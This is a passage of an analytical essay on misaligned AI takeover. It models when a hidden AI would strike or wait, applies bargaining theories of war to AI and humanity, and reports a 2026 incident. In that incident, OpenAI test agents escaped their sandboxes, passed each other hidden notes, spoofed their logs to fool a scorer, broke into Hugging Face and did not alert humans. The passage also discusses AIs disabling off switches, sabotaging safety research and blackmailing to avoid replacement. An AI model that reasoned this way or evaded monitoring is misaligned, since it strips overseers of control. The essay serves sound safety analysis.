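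If Δ is positive, the AI does better by fighting when people trust it. People who know this will pre-empt, and an AI that expects them to has nothing to gain by cooperating. Conflict is then the only equilibrium, meaning the only outcome in which neither side could do better by changing its own choice alone.

If Δ is negative, trust and cooperation are an equilibrium, but conflict may remain possible. People who expect an attack will pre-empt it, and an AI that expects to be pre-empted will fight if it would rather fight than be shut down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls this kind of mutual fear a security dilemma. To escape it, people would need good evidence that the AI was better off cooperating. Saklakov warns that checking this for a complex AI might take an impractical amount of computation.

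The conclusion that conflict is inevitable assumes that each side knows the other's incentives. In a covert takeover, people don't know the AI's incentives. They believe Δ is negative and trust the AI, so it can choose when to act. They might still find out in time, but *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that experts disagree on how likely this is.

The game also treats fighting as a single open act, which people may meet with their own attack. The formula behind it is less specific. Saklakov's examples of confrontation include using force, but also disabling the off switch and evading oversight, which an AI might do without anyone noticing. So the model helps explain when an AI would escape people's control, but it can't show that people would notice. It also can't represent an AI that gains control in many small steps.

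### When waiting pays

In Saklakov's model, confrontation always succeeds and always sets the AI back by the same amount, so the AI gains nothing by preparing. It either confronts people immediately or never does. Saklakov acknowledges that the analysis would be more complex if the AI could improve its chances by waiting, as the hidden AIs do in Bostrom's scenario of secret preparation and in *AI 2027*.

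A simple calculation can include this. Suppose an AI can strike now or wait a month, and that it loses everything if people discover, retrain or replace it in the meantime. The value of waiting is its chance of getting through the month multiplied by its chance of success at the end. The figures in these three cases are invented:

| Exposure risk per month | Chance of success now | Chance of success next month | Value of waiting | Better choice |
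|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.95 × 0.66 = 0.627 | Wait |
| 5% | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 × 0.92 = 0.874 | Strike |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.999 × 0.92 = 0.919 | Wait |

In the first case the AI is improving quickly enough to justify the risk of waiting. In the second it is much stronger, but another month would add little. If waiting carries a 5 percent risk of exposure, an AI that already had a better than 95 percent chance of success would strike however much it expected to improve, because waiting would leave it with at most a 95 percent chance.

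The AI in the third case is no stronger than the one in the second, and it expects the same improvement. It waits only because people have become much less likely to catch it. Perhaps it now writes the reports that its overseers read, or has a copy running somewhere they won't look. An AI that lowers its risk of being caught as it gains power might keep having reason to wait a little longer.

Among other simplifications, the calculation looks only one month ahead. If an AI expected to be certain of success after two months, waiting would be slightly better in the second case, because 0.95 × 0.95 × 1 is just over 0.90. The calculation also assumes that an AI gains nothing if it never turns on people. An AI that was already getting most of what it wanted would need a better chance of success before it risked losing that, as in the calculation about Buterin's defences.

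### The case for acting early

Exposure risk might be high even if nobody suspected the AI of anything. Further training could change its goals by accident. If an AI behaves well only to get through training, its hidden goal no longer affects how well it does in training, so training tends neither to correct that goal nor to preserve it. People might not care that one unintelligible goal had replaced another, but the change could be a total loss by the AI's own standards. Developers might also apply a new safety technique, or drop the model because a better one was available or because the company changed chief executives.

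If these dangers raised the exposure risk in the first case from 5 to 10 percent a month, waiting would be worth 0.90 × 0.66 = 0.594, slightly less than the 0.60 from striking now. Rival AIs could add to the pressure to strike, as they do for U3 in Clymer's story, because each new system might take over first or help people detect the others.

The first serious takeover attempt might therefore come from a fairly weak AI. It would have to understand why it might want power and think it had some chance of getting it, but it could still be worse than people at many mental tasks and make mistakes that a superintelligence would avoid. Defences that a superintelligence could anticipate might work against such an AI.

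There is some evidence that the prospect of replacement affects how current models behave. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) summarises Anthropic's tests of June 2025, in which models that learned a fictional company was about to replace them acted against the company in many cases, sometimes through simulated blackmail. But blackmailing a fictional manager is very different from trying to overpower humanity.

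One objection to the case for urgency is that an AI might learn to protect its goals during training before it became strong enough to attempt a takeover, so training would give it no reason to hurry. It might also accept small changes to its goals, or expect its successors to have similar ones. An AI with a poor chance of taking over would not have good reason to try merely because that chance was shrinking. It could instead trade with people, campaign for legal rights or argue openly for its values, and its arguments might outlast it.

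Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a fictional AI, CoCo-Q, that would like to seize power but never strikes. By March 2028 it has automated software engineering at a leading company, and it has reason to hurry because it expects a successor to replace it. It finds several security flaws in its data centre, but none offers a good enough chance of winning to justify the risk of getting caught, so it limits itself to occasionally sabotaging safety research. Nobody learns that it was misaligned. Its successor, CoCo-R, goes into use that December and eventually brings about a takeover.

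An AI that is certain to be replaced might seem to have nothing to lose, so CoCo-Q's restraint needs explaining. Such an AI could hope that its successor would share its goals or reward its help, or it could secretly try to shape the successor's training. Redwood Research doubts that any of these would work well, because two misaligned AIs may want quite different things, and a hidden AI would have to succeed at alignment where its makers had failed, with less feedback and without being noticed.

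Redwood Research therefore suggests giving such an AI something to lose. People could promise that if the AI revealed that it was misaligned, stopped its sabotage and didn't try to take over the company, they would donate money to a foundation that would serve its interests. The offer is mainly for AIs with at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control over the future. An AI with a good chance of winning, and a use for everything it could win, would probably ignore it.

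### The case for waiting decades

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, argues that an AI might be in no hurry. Since it does not age, it could spend decades gaining trust and becoming part of the power grids, banks, hospitals and supply chains that people rely on. It could gradually influence policy while people handed it more decisions for the sake of convenience and prosperity. By the time it openly took charge, people could offer only negligible resistance.

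*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives a more specific reason to wait. An AI trained to maximise rewards might want to take control of the mechanism that issues them and give itself the highest possible reward for ever. People would stop it if they discovered this, so it would have to hide its intention until it had a workable takeover plan. Even an AI with no immediate use for power could want to survive until then.

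In Saklakov's model, a more far-sighted AI has a stronger reason to confront people immediately, because it has a longer future to protect. Yampolskiy, by contrast, presents patience as a mark of intelligence. An AI that cares about the distant future would mind a delay less, but it would also have more to lose if people shut it down. How long it would wait therefore also depends on how quickly its chances of success improve and how likely people are to stop it in the meantime.

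The risk of exposure adds up over decades. At 5 percent a month, an AI would have about a 0.2 percent chance of staying hidden for ten years. At 0.1 percent a month, its chance would be 89 percent over ten years but only 55 percent over fifty. An AI doesn't age, but that helps little if its developers plan to replace it soon. To wait for decades, it would need to reduce its exposure risk almost to zero early on, probably by controlling its own monitoring and the design of its successors.

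A takeover may also be worth less to the AI than it seems. *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report by Carlsmith, points out that an AI planning to wait has to discount the value of a takeover because its goals might not last until it has an opportunity, the attempt might fail, and its share of the power might be small even if the attempt succeeded. If, hypothetically, its goals had a 50 percent chance of surviving, an opportunity had a 40 percent chance of arising and an attempt had a 50 percent chance of succeeding, its overall chance of success would be only 10 percent.

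Whether 10 percent is enough depends on what the AI wants. If it valued every additional paperclip as much as the last, the prospect of filling the universe with them could outweigh much steeper discounts. An AI with modest wants might do better by simply doing its job.

Carlsmith also describes a case in which other AIs make waiting more attractive. A model at a second-rank company might expect a general AI uprising within a few years. It would only need to survive until then and join in, even if it couldn't take over by itself. Whether rival AIs give it a reason to wait or to hurry therefore depends on whether it expects to share in their victory or be defeated by them.

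If an AI managed to wait as long as Yampolskiy imagines, it would have little left to accomplish with an open strike, as in *AI 2027*.

### How defenders change the timing

Better monitoring makes waiting more dangerous for a hidden AI, so it can provoke an earlier attack. Suppose an AI would have a 20 percent chance of success today, and that this would rise to 40, 60, 75, 85 and 90 percent after one, two, three, four and five years. If the AI picks the time that gives it the best overall chance, the effect of its exposure risk would be as follows:

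| Exposure risk per year | Best time to strike | Chance it gets to strike | Chance the strike succeeds | Overall chance of takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | After 4 years | 66% | 85% | 56% |
| 30% | After 2 years | 49% | 60% | 29% |
| 60% | Immediately | 100% | 20% | 20% |

In this example, better monitoring always makes a takeover less likely. This holds generally as long as monitoring doesn't improve the AI's chance of winning a fight, because a higher exposure risk makes every plan that involves waiting less likely to succeed and doesn't help any other plan. But when the exposure risk reaches 60 percent, the AI is certain to attack, even though it will probably fail.

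Whether people should accept this depends on how much damage a failed attack would do. Sotala warns that even an AI that loses could cause a catastrophe. A government might reasonably prefer the certainty of an attack on a few data centres to a 56 percent chance of losing everything, but it would have more reason to hesitate if the AI already had access to a biological weapon.

Defenders can reduce this danger by making an attack less likely to succeed before they make discovery more likely. For example, they can separate the laboratories and power stations from the AI's network before the new monitoring begins, so that the AI has less to attack with. They can also make inspections a surprise, because an AI that knows the date of an inspection, as it would with a fixed annual drill, can choose to strike first. In the first of the monthly cases, suppose the AI learns that an inspection next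 month has a 50 percent chance of exposing it. Waiting is then worth only 0.50 × 0.66 = 0.33, compared with 0.60 for an immediate strike.

A lower exposure risk has the opposite effect. As monitoring lapses, the AI has more time to prepare, and it may eventually be so safe that it no longer needs to attack. The absence of attacks is therefore weak evidence that there is no hidden AI, since a secure one would have no need to attack. In Saklakov's model, people could even remove the AI's incentive to attack by giving up the ability to shut it down, but they would be avoiding a war over control by conceding control in advance.

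### When a failed attempt would help

If an AI attacked early and lost, people would have much better evidence of the danger than any test could give them. They might accept restrictions they had rejected as too expensive, and governments that distrusted one another might cooperate against a common threat. This would require the attack to fail while people could still shut the AI down and enough of their institutions survived to respond. People would also have to recognise that an AI was behind the attack, or the AI might try again.

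Exposing an AI can be useful even if what it did fell well short of a takeover attempt. OpenAI, for example, strengthened its monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. But the AIs that people catch early are likely to be the least careful. An overconfident AI might attack with a hopeless plan while a more cautious one in the same data centre keeps working and learns from the failure. People might then conclude, after defeating one bad planner, that they could defeat any AI.

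How people respond would matter as much as the failure itself. If a company merely trained its model until the attacks stopped, much as OpenBrain patches Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, the model might keep the same goal and learn to wait.

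## The bargaining model of war applied to AI and humanity

An AI that wants more than people will freely give it can also negotiate. Countries with opposed interests usually do, because war destroys things that both sides want. Political scientists have spent decades working out why countries sometimes fight anyway. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies their answers to AI and concludes that people and AIs might well go to war even if both sides acted rationally.

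Goldstein defines war as a "large-scale, violent, sustained conflict, fought for the sake of achieving some goal". Yudkowsky's attack, in which everyone dies in the same second, isn't sustained, and the fifteen years of maintenance rules aren't violent, so neither would count as war. U3's campaign of several months would count. Therefore, even if Goldstein is right that war is likely, it doesn't follow that a covert takeover has to end in a strike. But his reasons why two sides fail to settle are also relevant to an AI choosing between a strike and something quieter.

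Goldstein considers AIs whose goals conflict with people's, who can anticipate what people will do, and who have roughly human power, which is enough to carry out cyberattacks, drone attacks or bioterrorism. He excludes vastly stronger AIs, such as Bostrom's superintelligence, because the model assumes that both sides lose by fighting, and an AI that strong would lose almost nothing. He describes the range he covers as a wide middle, but an AI that improved quickly might pass through it in months.

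The AIs would not need their own state to fight a war. Goldstein points out that most wars today are civil wars, and that loosely coordinated AIs could fight one inside a human country, much as guerrillas do.

### Why settling usually beats fighting

The model comes from the political scientist James Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). In his simplest example, two people have to divide $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30.

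The same reasoning works for an AI and humanity. Let everything they are fighting over be worth 1, and suppose that the winner takes all of it. The AI would win with probability *p*, and war would cost the AI *a* and people *h*. The AI can then expect *p* − *a* from a war, and people can expect 1 − *p* − *h*. The AI prefers a settlement if its share is larger than *p* − *a*. People prefer one if what is left for them is more than 1 − *p* − *h*, which means that the AI's share must be smaller than *p* + *h*. Both sides therefore prefer any AI share between

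*p* − *a* and *p* + *h*

In a simplified example where *p* = 0.5 and war would cost each side 0.1, the AI's share could be anything from 0.4 to 0.6. The gap between these limits equals the combined cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for agreement.

Fearon assumes that the two sides can divide what is at stake, and that neither prefers a gamble to a guaranteed share equal to the gamble's average value. An AI that cared only about complete control would not fit these assumptions, since partial control would be worth nothing to it. For other AIs, the question is why the two sides might fail to reach a bargain that both would prefer to fighting.

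### Misjudging the other side

One reason two sides go to war instead of making a deal is that they disagree about who would win. In 1904 Russia's leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while Japan's chief of staff thought his side had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan repeatedly offered compromises, but the Russians refused to make real concessions because they didn't believe Japan would dare to fight. As Fearon explains, Japan could not easily correct them, because they had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its army, and revealing its plan for winning might have made the plan fail.

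Goldstein expects mistakes about the odds of winning to be unusually common between people and AIs. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely it is to win a war. Nobody has fought an AI before, germs and poison gas don't hurt computers, and an AI may behave differently in a new situation from how it behaved in testing. People and AIs may also analyse the same evidence differently, and each side has a motive to bluff. If people put the AI's chance of winning at 0.1, the AI puts it at 0.6, and fighting would do each side damage worth 0.1 of what is at stake, then people will concede at most 0.2 of the stakes, while the AI will insist on at least 0.5.

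Goldstein also suspects that many people will refuse to see AIs as anything but docile servants, and so will not consider bargaining with them. In an open dispute, this overconfidence makes war more likely because people reject demands they should take seriously. But a covert AI makes no demands for people to reject, so the same overconfidence would give it years of peace in which to gain power.

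### When one side is growing stronger

A settlement can also fail because one side expects to become more powerful and can't commit to not using its new power. This gives the other side a reason to fight a *preventive war* now to avoid being weaker later. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, for example, to stop Iraq from developing nuclear weapons.

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect a large shift of power towards AI. More data and computing power make AI systems predictably better, some abilities appear suddenly as systems grow, and AIs may help improve AI. Sudden jumps worry him most, because rivals may be able to adjust peacefully to gradual change.

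To continue the illustration, suppose the AI's chance of winning will jump from 0.5 to 0.9 next year and stay there. The settlements that both sides prefer to war will then give the AI between 0.8 and 1.0. People who foresee this can fight now and expect 0.4, or wait and get at most 0.2.

The AI could try to keep the peace by giving people everything for the first year. If people value each year at 90 percent of the one before, the first year makes up a tenth of the total value of the future. Peace would then be worth at most 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28 to them, which is still less than 0.4. The AI might also promise never to take more than half, but nothing would hold it to that promise once it was stronger. In Fearon's account, the declining side fights because it fears the peace it would later have to accept, not because it expects an attack.

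People who don't see the shift coming have no reason to fight. They believe that *p* will stay at 0.5, so they are content with a share of about half. When the AI reveals its strength a year later, a war would bring them 1 − 0.9 − 0.1 = 0, so they do no worse by accepting whatever it offers. By concealing the shift, the AI avoids the war that informed people would have fought, and it can then use a threat instead of a strike.

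But a threat works only if people believe it, and the AI has the same problem as Japan. Suppose that its advantage depends on a secret plan, and that revealing enough of the plan to convince people would reduce its chance of winning from 0.9 to 0.6. It could then get a share of at most 0.7 by threatening people, whereas a surprise attack would be worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it would do better to strike. An AI whose advantage lay in a million robots could reveal them, because knowing about the robots wouldn't be enough for people to get rid of them. In Clymer's story, U3 threatens governments only after its disease has killed a fifth of humanity, when it no longer has to describe what it can do.

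Goldstein proposes reducing the danger by measuring AI capabilities better and limiting how fast they grow. In this example, better measurement would stop the two sides from disagreeing about *p*, but it might also reveal a shift that people would go to war to prevent. A limit on growth would remove the reason for that war. The example also shows that avoiding war and keeping control are different aims, since people who stay at peace because they don't know about the shift end up with the smallest share.

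Some bargains would themselves shift power. Goldstein's first example is a dispute over whether AIs may improve themselves, because allowing a little self-improvement means allowing a small shift in power. He sees the same difficulty with the off switch. An AI that agrees to have one, or people who give it up, would be weaker in every later dispute. This suggests that shutdown would be one of the hardest issues to settle openly, which gives an AI a further reason to deal with the switch in secret.

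### Wars without agreed limits

Goldstein's remaining cause concerns how a war would escalate. Enemies often limit their wars without a formal agreement. They may stop at a river, spare cities or avoid nuclear weapons, because each expects the other to recognise the same limit. The economist Thomas Schelling called such obvious limits focal points. In Goldstein's version, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if neither does, and a side that holds back alone gets nothing. Both would prefer a limited war, but each will hold back only if it expects the other to do so.

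Many familiar limits on war depend on the enemies being similar. A country may spare its enemy's civilians partly to protect its own, but AIs may have no civilians, cities or farmland that people could spare in return. Their data centres may stand inside human cities, so people might be unable to attack them without killing the people who live nearby. Goldstein therefore fears that a war with AIs would tend towards total war, in which each side tries to disable the other completely. If so, even a limited open attack could quickly become a fight for control of everything. U3's staged naval strike would have been such an attack if people had traced it to U3.

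He suggests creating limits by giving AIs a territory, perhaps Antarctica, so that there would be a border to fight over. Governments could also publish "price lists", an idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, naming the computing cluster an AI would lose for each city it destroyed. But a territory would give AIs the safe base that Karnofsky thinks they need, and a price list can't deter an attacker whom nobody can identify.

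People might start the war themselves. Goldstein warns that leaders could blame AIs for lost jobs and attack them to distract voters from other failures. A hidden AI would then be much more likely to be exposed, even though nobody suspected it of anything in particular.

### Who draws first

Bargaining becomes harder still when the side that strikes first is more likely to win. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace, and they can't rely on the threat of later punishment because the victim would be dead.

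Suppose the AI would win with probability 0.8 if it struck first, but only 0.3 if people did. If war had costs of 0.1 for each side, the AI would keep the peace only if its share were above 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and people would keep it only if the AI's share were below 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Any division would therefore give at least one side a reason to attack. Powell (2006) attributes both first-strike problems like this one and preventive wars to large, rapid shifts in power.

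Fearon doubts that this logic alone has caused many wars. Even the European leaders of 1914, who thought striking first gave a great advantage, had lived in peace with the same weapons until that July. He thinks first-strike advantages mostly make other disputes harder to settle. People and powerful AIs would have no comparable record of peace to reassure them.

Mutual fear could also push people and AI towards a first strike, a security dilemma that *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* describes. According to the paper, people could stop a determined AI only before it became superintelligent, which would add to the pressure on both sides to act early.

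In a covert takeover, only the AI knows there is a conflict. People who suspect nothing won't attack first, so the AI has less reason to attack out of fear, although a routine upgrade could still end its plans. In discussing conflict between states, the paper notes that after a secret cyberattack, a country could enter a confrontation without knowing that the enemy had already compromised its systems. Likewise, people who finally decided to use an off switch might discover that an AI had disabled it long before.

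The paper also suggests that politicians who regard superintelligence as science fiction are less likely to bomb a rival's data centres but more likely to underestimate the risk of a rogue AI. Disbelief would likewise reduce the risk of war between people and a hidden AI, but it would leave the AI free to prepare.

### Attack and defence

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the severity of such fears depends on two things. The first is the *offence-defence balance*, or whether it is easier to take what others hold than to defend what one has. The second is whether countries can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defence. A tank, unlike a fixed fortress, can be used either to invade or to repel an invasion. According to Salib and Goldstein's summary of the argument in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), rational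 actors prefer to act offensively if attack seems to have the advantage and nobody can distinguish offensive positions from defensive ones.

The bargaining model assumes that each side knows who its opponent is. When an AI is hidden, only the AI knows this, so people may prepare for a war against the wrong opponent. In *AI 2027*, the United States and China arm because they fear each other, and in doing so give their AIs factories and robots. The weapons they built might well have improved each country's defences against the other, but they left both countries defenceless against the AIs that ran them.

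The theory also assumes that gaining control requires an attack. It can still be useful for some steps of a covert takeover, such as an AI breaking into a bank or a laboratory, where it makes sense to ask whether the attacker or the defender has the advantage. But that question hardly arises when officials approve another maintenance rule or the last trained engineer retires, because people with excellent defences can still give away what those defences were protecting.

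Jervis's distinction between means of attack and means of defence is also hard to apply to AI. An AI that finds security flaws for engineers to fix could also exploit them, and a laboratory that develops vaccines could develop diseases. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* adds that nobody can count AI as they count planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are often badly wrong. Even an inspector with full access to a data centre might not be able to tell whether its AI was preparing to attack.

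People could install air filters and store food without provoking an AI, because these defences can't hurt it. But they mostly protect lives rather than people's control. An off switch protects that control, but a misaligned AI would see it as a threat to its survival. People may therefore be unable to secure their control with purely defensive measures, because any means of stopping an AI also threatens it.

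### A sudden grab or many small ones

Security experts use other concepts for conflicts in which one side avoids open war. One is the *fait accompli*, in which one side quickly seizes a limited gain and its opponent must either accept the loss or fight to reverse it. Fearon's model of growing powers includes this choice. In each period, the rising state sets new terms, and the other state either accepts them or goes to war.

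An ordinary fait accompli succeeds because the victim sees the loss and decides it isn't worth fighting over. A hidden AI that copies itself to servers abroad doesn't need anyone's acceptance, so the concept applies only once people find the copies. The AI can then point out that it already runs the ports and hospitals, and that removing it would do more harm than leaving it alone. U3 could make a similar argument at OpenEye, where removing it would take almost six months of work. The best defence is to make reversal easy, for example by keeping clean backups and staff who can run the ports by hand. People could then undo the AI's gains before deciding whether to fight a war over them.

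*Salami tactics* involve making a series of small gains, each too minor to justify a war. Opponents who expect further demands may refuse the first one. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands that Stalin apparently considered necessary for defending Leningrad. Fearon explains that the Finns feared Stalin would use the islands to press for more. The Winter War followed, although neither side wanted it.

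Fearon adds that war over such territory should happen only if even the smallest possible concession would greatly change the odds of victory. If the two sides can transfer power in small enough steps, they can keep adjusting the bargain instead of fighting. In the illustration, suppose the AI's chance of winning rises by 0.05 a year, from 0.5 to 0.9 over eight years, rather than all at once. Each year the AI makes an offer, and people either accept it or fight.

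In the first year, the AI must match the 0.4 that people expect from fighting immediately. If they wait a year, fighting will be worth 0.35. An offer of 85 percent of everything for the first year is just enough:

0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.4

By the same calculation, the AI has to offer 80 percent in the second year, 75 percent in the third, and 50 percent in the eighth. After that it can take everything. People who knew this in advance would still gain nothing by fighting at any point, so they would live well for eight years and then lose everything without a strike.

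The result depends on how much people care about the future. If they valued each year at 99 percent of the one before, even receiving everything in the first year would not compensate them for their weaker position afterward, so they would fight at the first loss of power. A public that thought about its grandchildren would be harder to buy off gradually than one that thought mostly about next year's income.

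A hidden AI can gain control in small steps without giving anything in return, because nobody knows that the gains all go to the same actor. The officials who approve the maintenance rules see fifteen years of small improvements. People could protect themselves by setting a limit in advance, such as a rule that nobody may remove the last manual control from a power station. The limit would be easy to recognise, like a river on a battlefield, and officials could enforce it without proving that an AI was behind a proposal to remove the control.

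Salami tactics stop working when an AI reaches a step that it can't divide. An off switch either works or doesn't, but an AI could make it less useful little by little, by placing copies of itself elsewhere, making more services depend on the AI and winning over the officials who would use the switch. Other obstacles might be impossible to remove gradually, such as the disconnected military laboratories that Sable can't reach. An AI that had gained everything else quietly would be most likely to need a strike to overcome obstacles of this kind.

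### Rights as an alternative to war

Salib and Goldstein propose to change an AI's incentives by giving it legal rights. Under current law, an AI belongs to the company that made it, and the company may delete or retrain it at will. They describe the resulting conflict as a game in which each side either attacks the other or ignores it. Higher numbers are better for the side that receives them:

| | AI attacks | AI ignores people |
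|---|---|---|
| **People attack** | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AI 0 |
| **People ignore AI** | People 0, AI 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other side does. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their exact size, and that ranking depends on Salib and Goldstein's explicit assumptions, including that attackers have the advantage. Unlike in Saklakov's game between trust and pre-emption, an AI does better by attacking even if it fully expects people to leave it alone.

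In the bargaining model as applied to AI and humanity, an attack need not be violent. Human attacks include shutting an AI down or retraining it, as companies routinely do with old software. AI attacks include any strategy that might stop people from pursuing their goals, so a covert takeover counts. The model supports the claim that an AI has a motive to disempower people, but not the claim that it would do so openly. It also exposes a conflict of interest, because a company gains by replacing a misaligned AI while everyone shares the risk that the AI will retaliate.

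Salib and Goldstein argue that threatening AIs with punishment would not help much, because a misaligned AI already expects people to shut it down. A legal right not to be shut down would be hard to trust, since people might withdraw it as AIs grew more powerful. It would also help AIs only at people's expense. They instead propose giving AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damage, as companies can.

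No court could enforce a contract in which AIs and people promised not to destroy each other, because the destroyed side could not sue. But courts could enforce billions of smaller contracts, such as one that gives an AI computing time for its own projects in return for a cancer treatment. Both sides would gain from each exchange and would lose all future exchanges if they fought.

Suppose that future trade would add 2,500 to each side's 3,000. Peace would then be worth 5,500 to each side, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. An AI that expected people to keep the peace would have a reason to keep it too. An AI that expected an attack would still attack, since it would get 1,000 instead of nothing. Trade therefore makes peace possible, but each side still has to trust the other to keep it.

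Rights might also give a hidden AI a reason to reveal itself, because it could then pursue some of its goals without pretending to share its makers' goals. Redwood Research's proposed deals with early schemers rely on a similar incentive. However, the same rights would help an AI that preferred to stay hidden. It could legally buy servers it would otherwise have to steal or rent through helpers, and build up wealth without arousing suspicion. Even if it kept its contracts for twenty years, that would be weak evidence of its intentions if it had never stood to gain by breaking them.

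The main objection is that a vastly stronger AI would have no need to keep its bargains. Salib and Goldstein accept that some future AIs might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them, and they limit their argument to AIs of moderate power. But they expect these moderately powerful AIs to include some that are better than people at every task. Because of comparative advantage, such an AI might still gain by paying people to do simpler work and spending its own time on something more valuable.

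Comparative advantage gives an AI a reason to trade with people, but not necessarily to leave them their land and energy, which might be worth more to the AI than their work. In the bargaining model, an AI that has a 99 percent chance of winning a war, and would lose the equivalent of 1 percent of what is at stake by fighting, has no reason to accept a share below 98 percent. The remaining 2 percent of a much richer world might still support everyone in comfort. But if the AI's losses from fighting fell towards zero and its victory became certain, it would have no reason to leave people even that.

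## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

Nobody has yet caught an AI trying to take over the world, so these models of timing and bargaining cannot be checked against a real attempt. The best-documented case of AI agents attacking people's systems without permission is much smaller. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Their goal was to pass a test, but the attack still provides rare evidence of how long people take to notice, identify and stop such agents.

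### How a test led to an attack

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can break into a piece of software by using a specific flaw. OpenAI gave it to tens of thousands of agents and switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, to find out the most the models could do. About 95 percent of the agents involved in the incident were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

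Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. Each agent ran in its own sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access, which should have prevented any discussion. But they all installed software from the same server, and on 8 July some of them discovered that they could leave each other notes there.

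In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research studied these notes and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought. They found that by 13 July roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The agents assigned each other work, vetoed each other's plans and eventually used cryptographic signatures to prevent impersonation. Some ruined their own chances on the test to gather information for the other agents.

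Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the secret codes that counted as answers, but they believed the scoring system would also read their records and reject any code obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes. Instead, they looked for ways to fool the scorer. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face account passwords that users had accidentally exposed online. By the next afternoon agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and in under 13 hours they went from controlling one small part of the system to having administrator access across several groups of machines.

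According to OpenAI's report, the agents were trying to find solutions to copy, while Wijk and colleagues think they mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. The two accounts overlap. Of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. Neither investigation found agents seeking lasting control over anyone. Fortune (2026) reports that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's analysis, thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The damage was also limited. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, notes that the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, apparently connected with tests of this kind.

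### Whom the agents tried to deceive

An AI planning a covert takeover has to hide its aims from people, but these agents mostly tried to deceive machines. They developed a way to make their records show one command while they ran another, and Wijk and colleagues found small trials of it in about 7 percent of the records. The agents often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks, but very rarely about avoiding human attention. The clearest exceptions were a few malicious files, which they gave dull, misleading descriptions. The agents described their tricks openly in their reasoning, which OpenAI could read.

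There may have been subtler deception that nobody found. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They did not notice it lying but are not confident that they would have.

The agents did not report one another either. Only three to six of them, fewer than one in 200, considered alerting a human, and none did. Many recognised that the attack went beyond their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset because it regarded this as manipulating a real person. But more than 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours joined the attack.

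This is weak evidence against Davidson's suggestion that an AI might inform on its fellow plotters. It is weak because nearly all the agents were copies of one model, nobody had offered them a reward, and some could see no way to reach a human.

### Three delays

To stop an attack like this, people have to detect it, work out who is responsible and contain the agents. Hugging Face and OpenAI took very different amounts of time over each:

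| Delay | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| From act to detection | At most two and a half days | About 11 days |
| From detection to attribution | About a week | About a day |
| From attribution to containment | None, as it had already cut the agents off | Up to nine days, although the first shutdowns came before attribution |

The agents first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers early on 11 July, and the company cut off their access on 13 July. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it used its own AI to detect and analyse the intrusion. OpenAI took much longer to notice that its agents had escaped. They had reached the internet early on 8 July, but the alert that led to their discovery came on 19 July. That alert concerned agents that were breaking into OpenAI's own research network, not the intrusion at Hugging Face.

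OpenAI had received earlier warnings, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) criticises it for missing them or failing to act on them. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the network. The staff on duty traced this to ExploitGym and saw that agents were leaving each other messages, but advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 4 July the agents crashed the shared server by creating too much traffic. Investigators found that agents had gained administrator control of it, so they rebuilt it and closed the security hole, but OpenAI treated the problem as a server fault rather than a problem with the agents' behaviour. The leaders responsible for detecting incidents still didn't grasp that agents were communicating when testing resumed on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet just after midnight.

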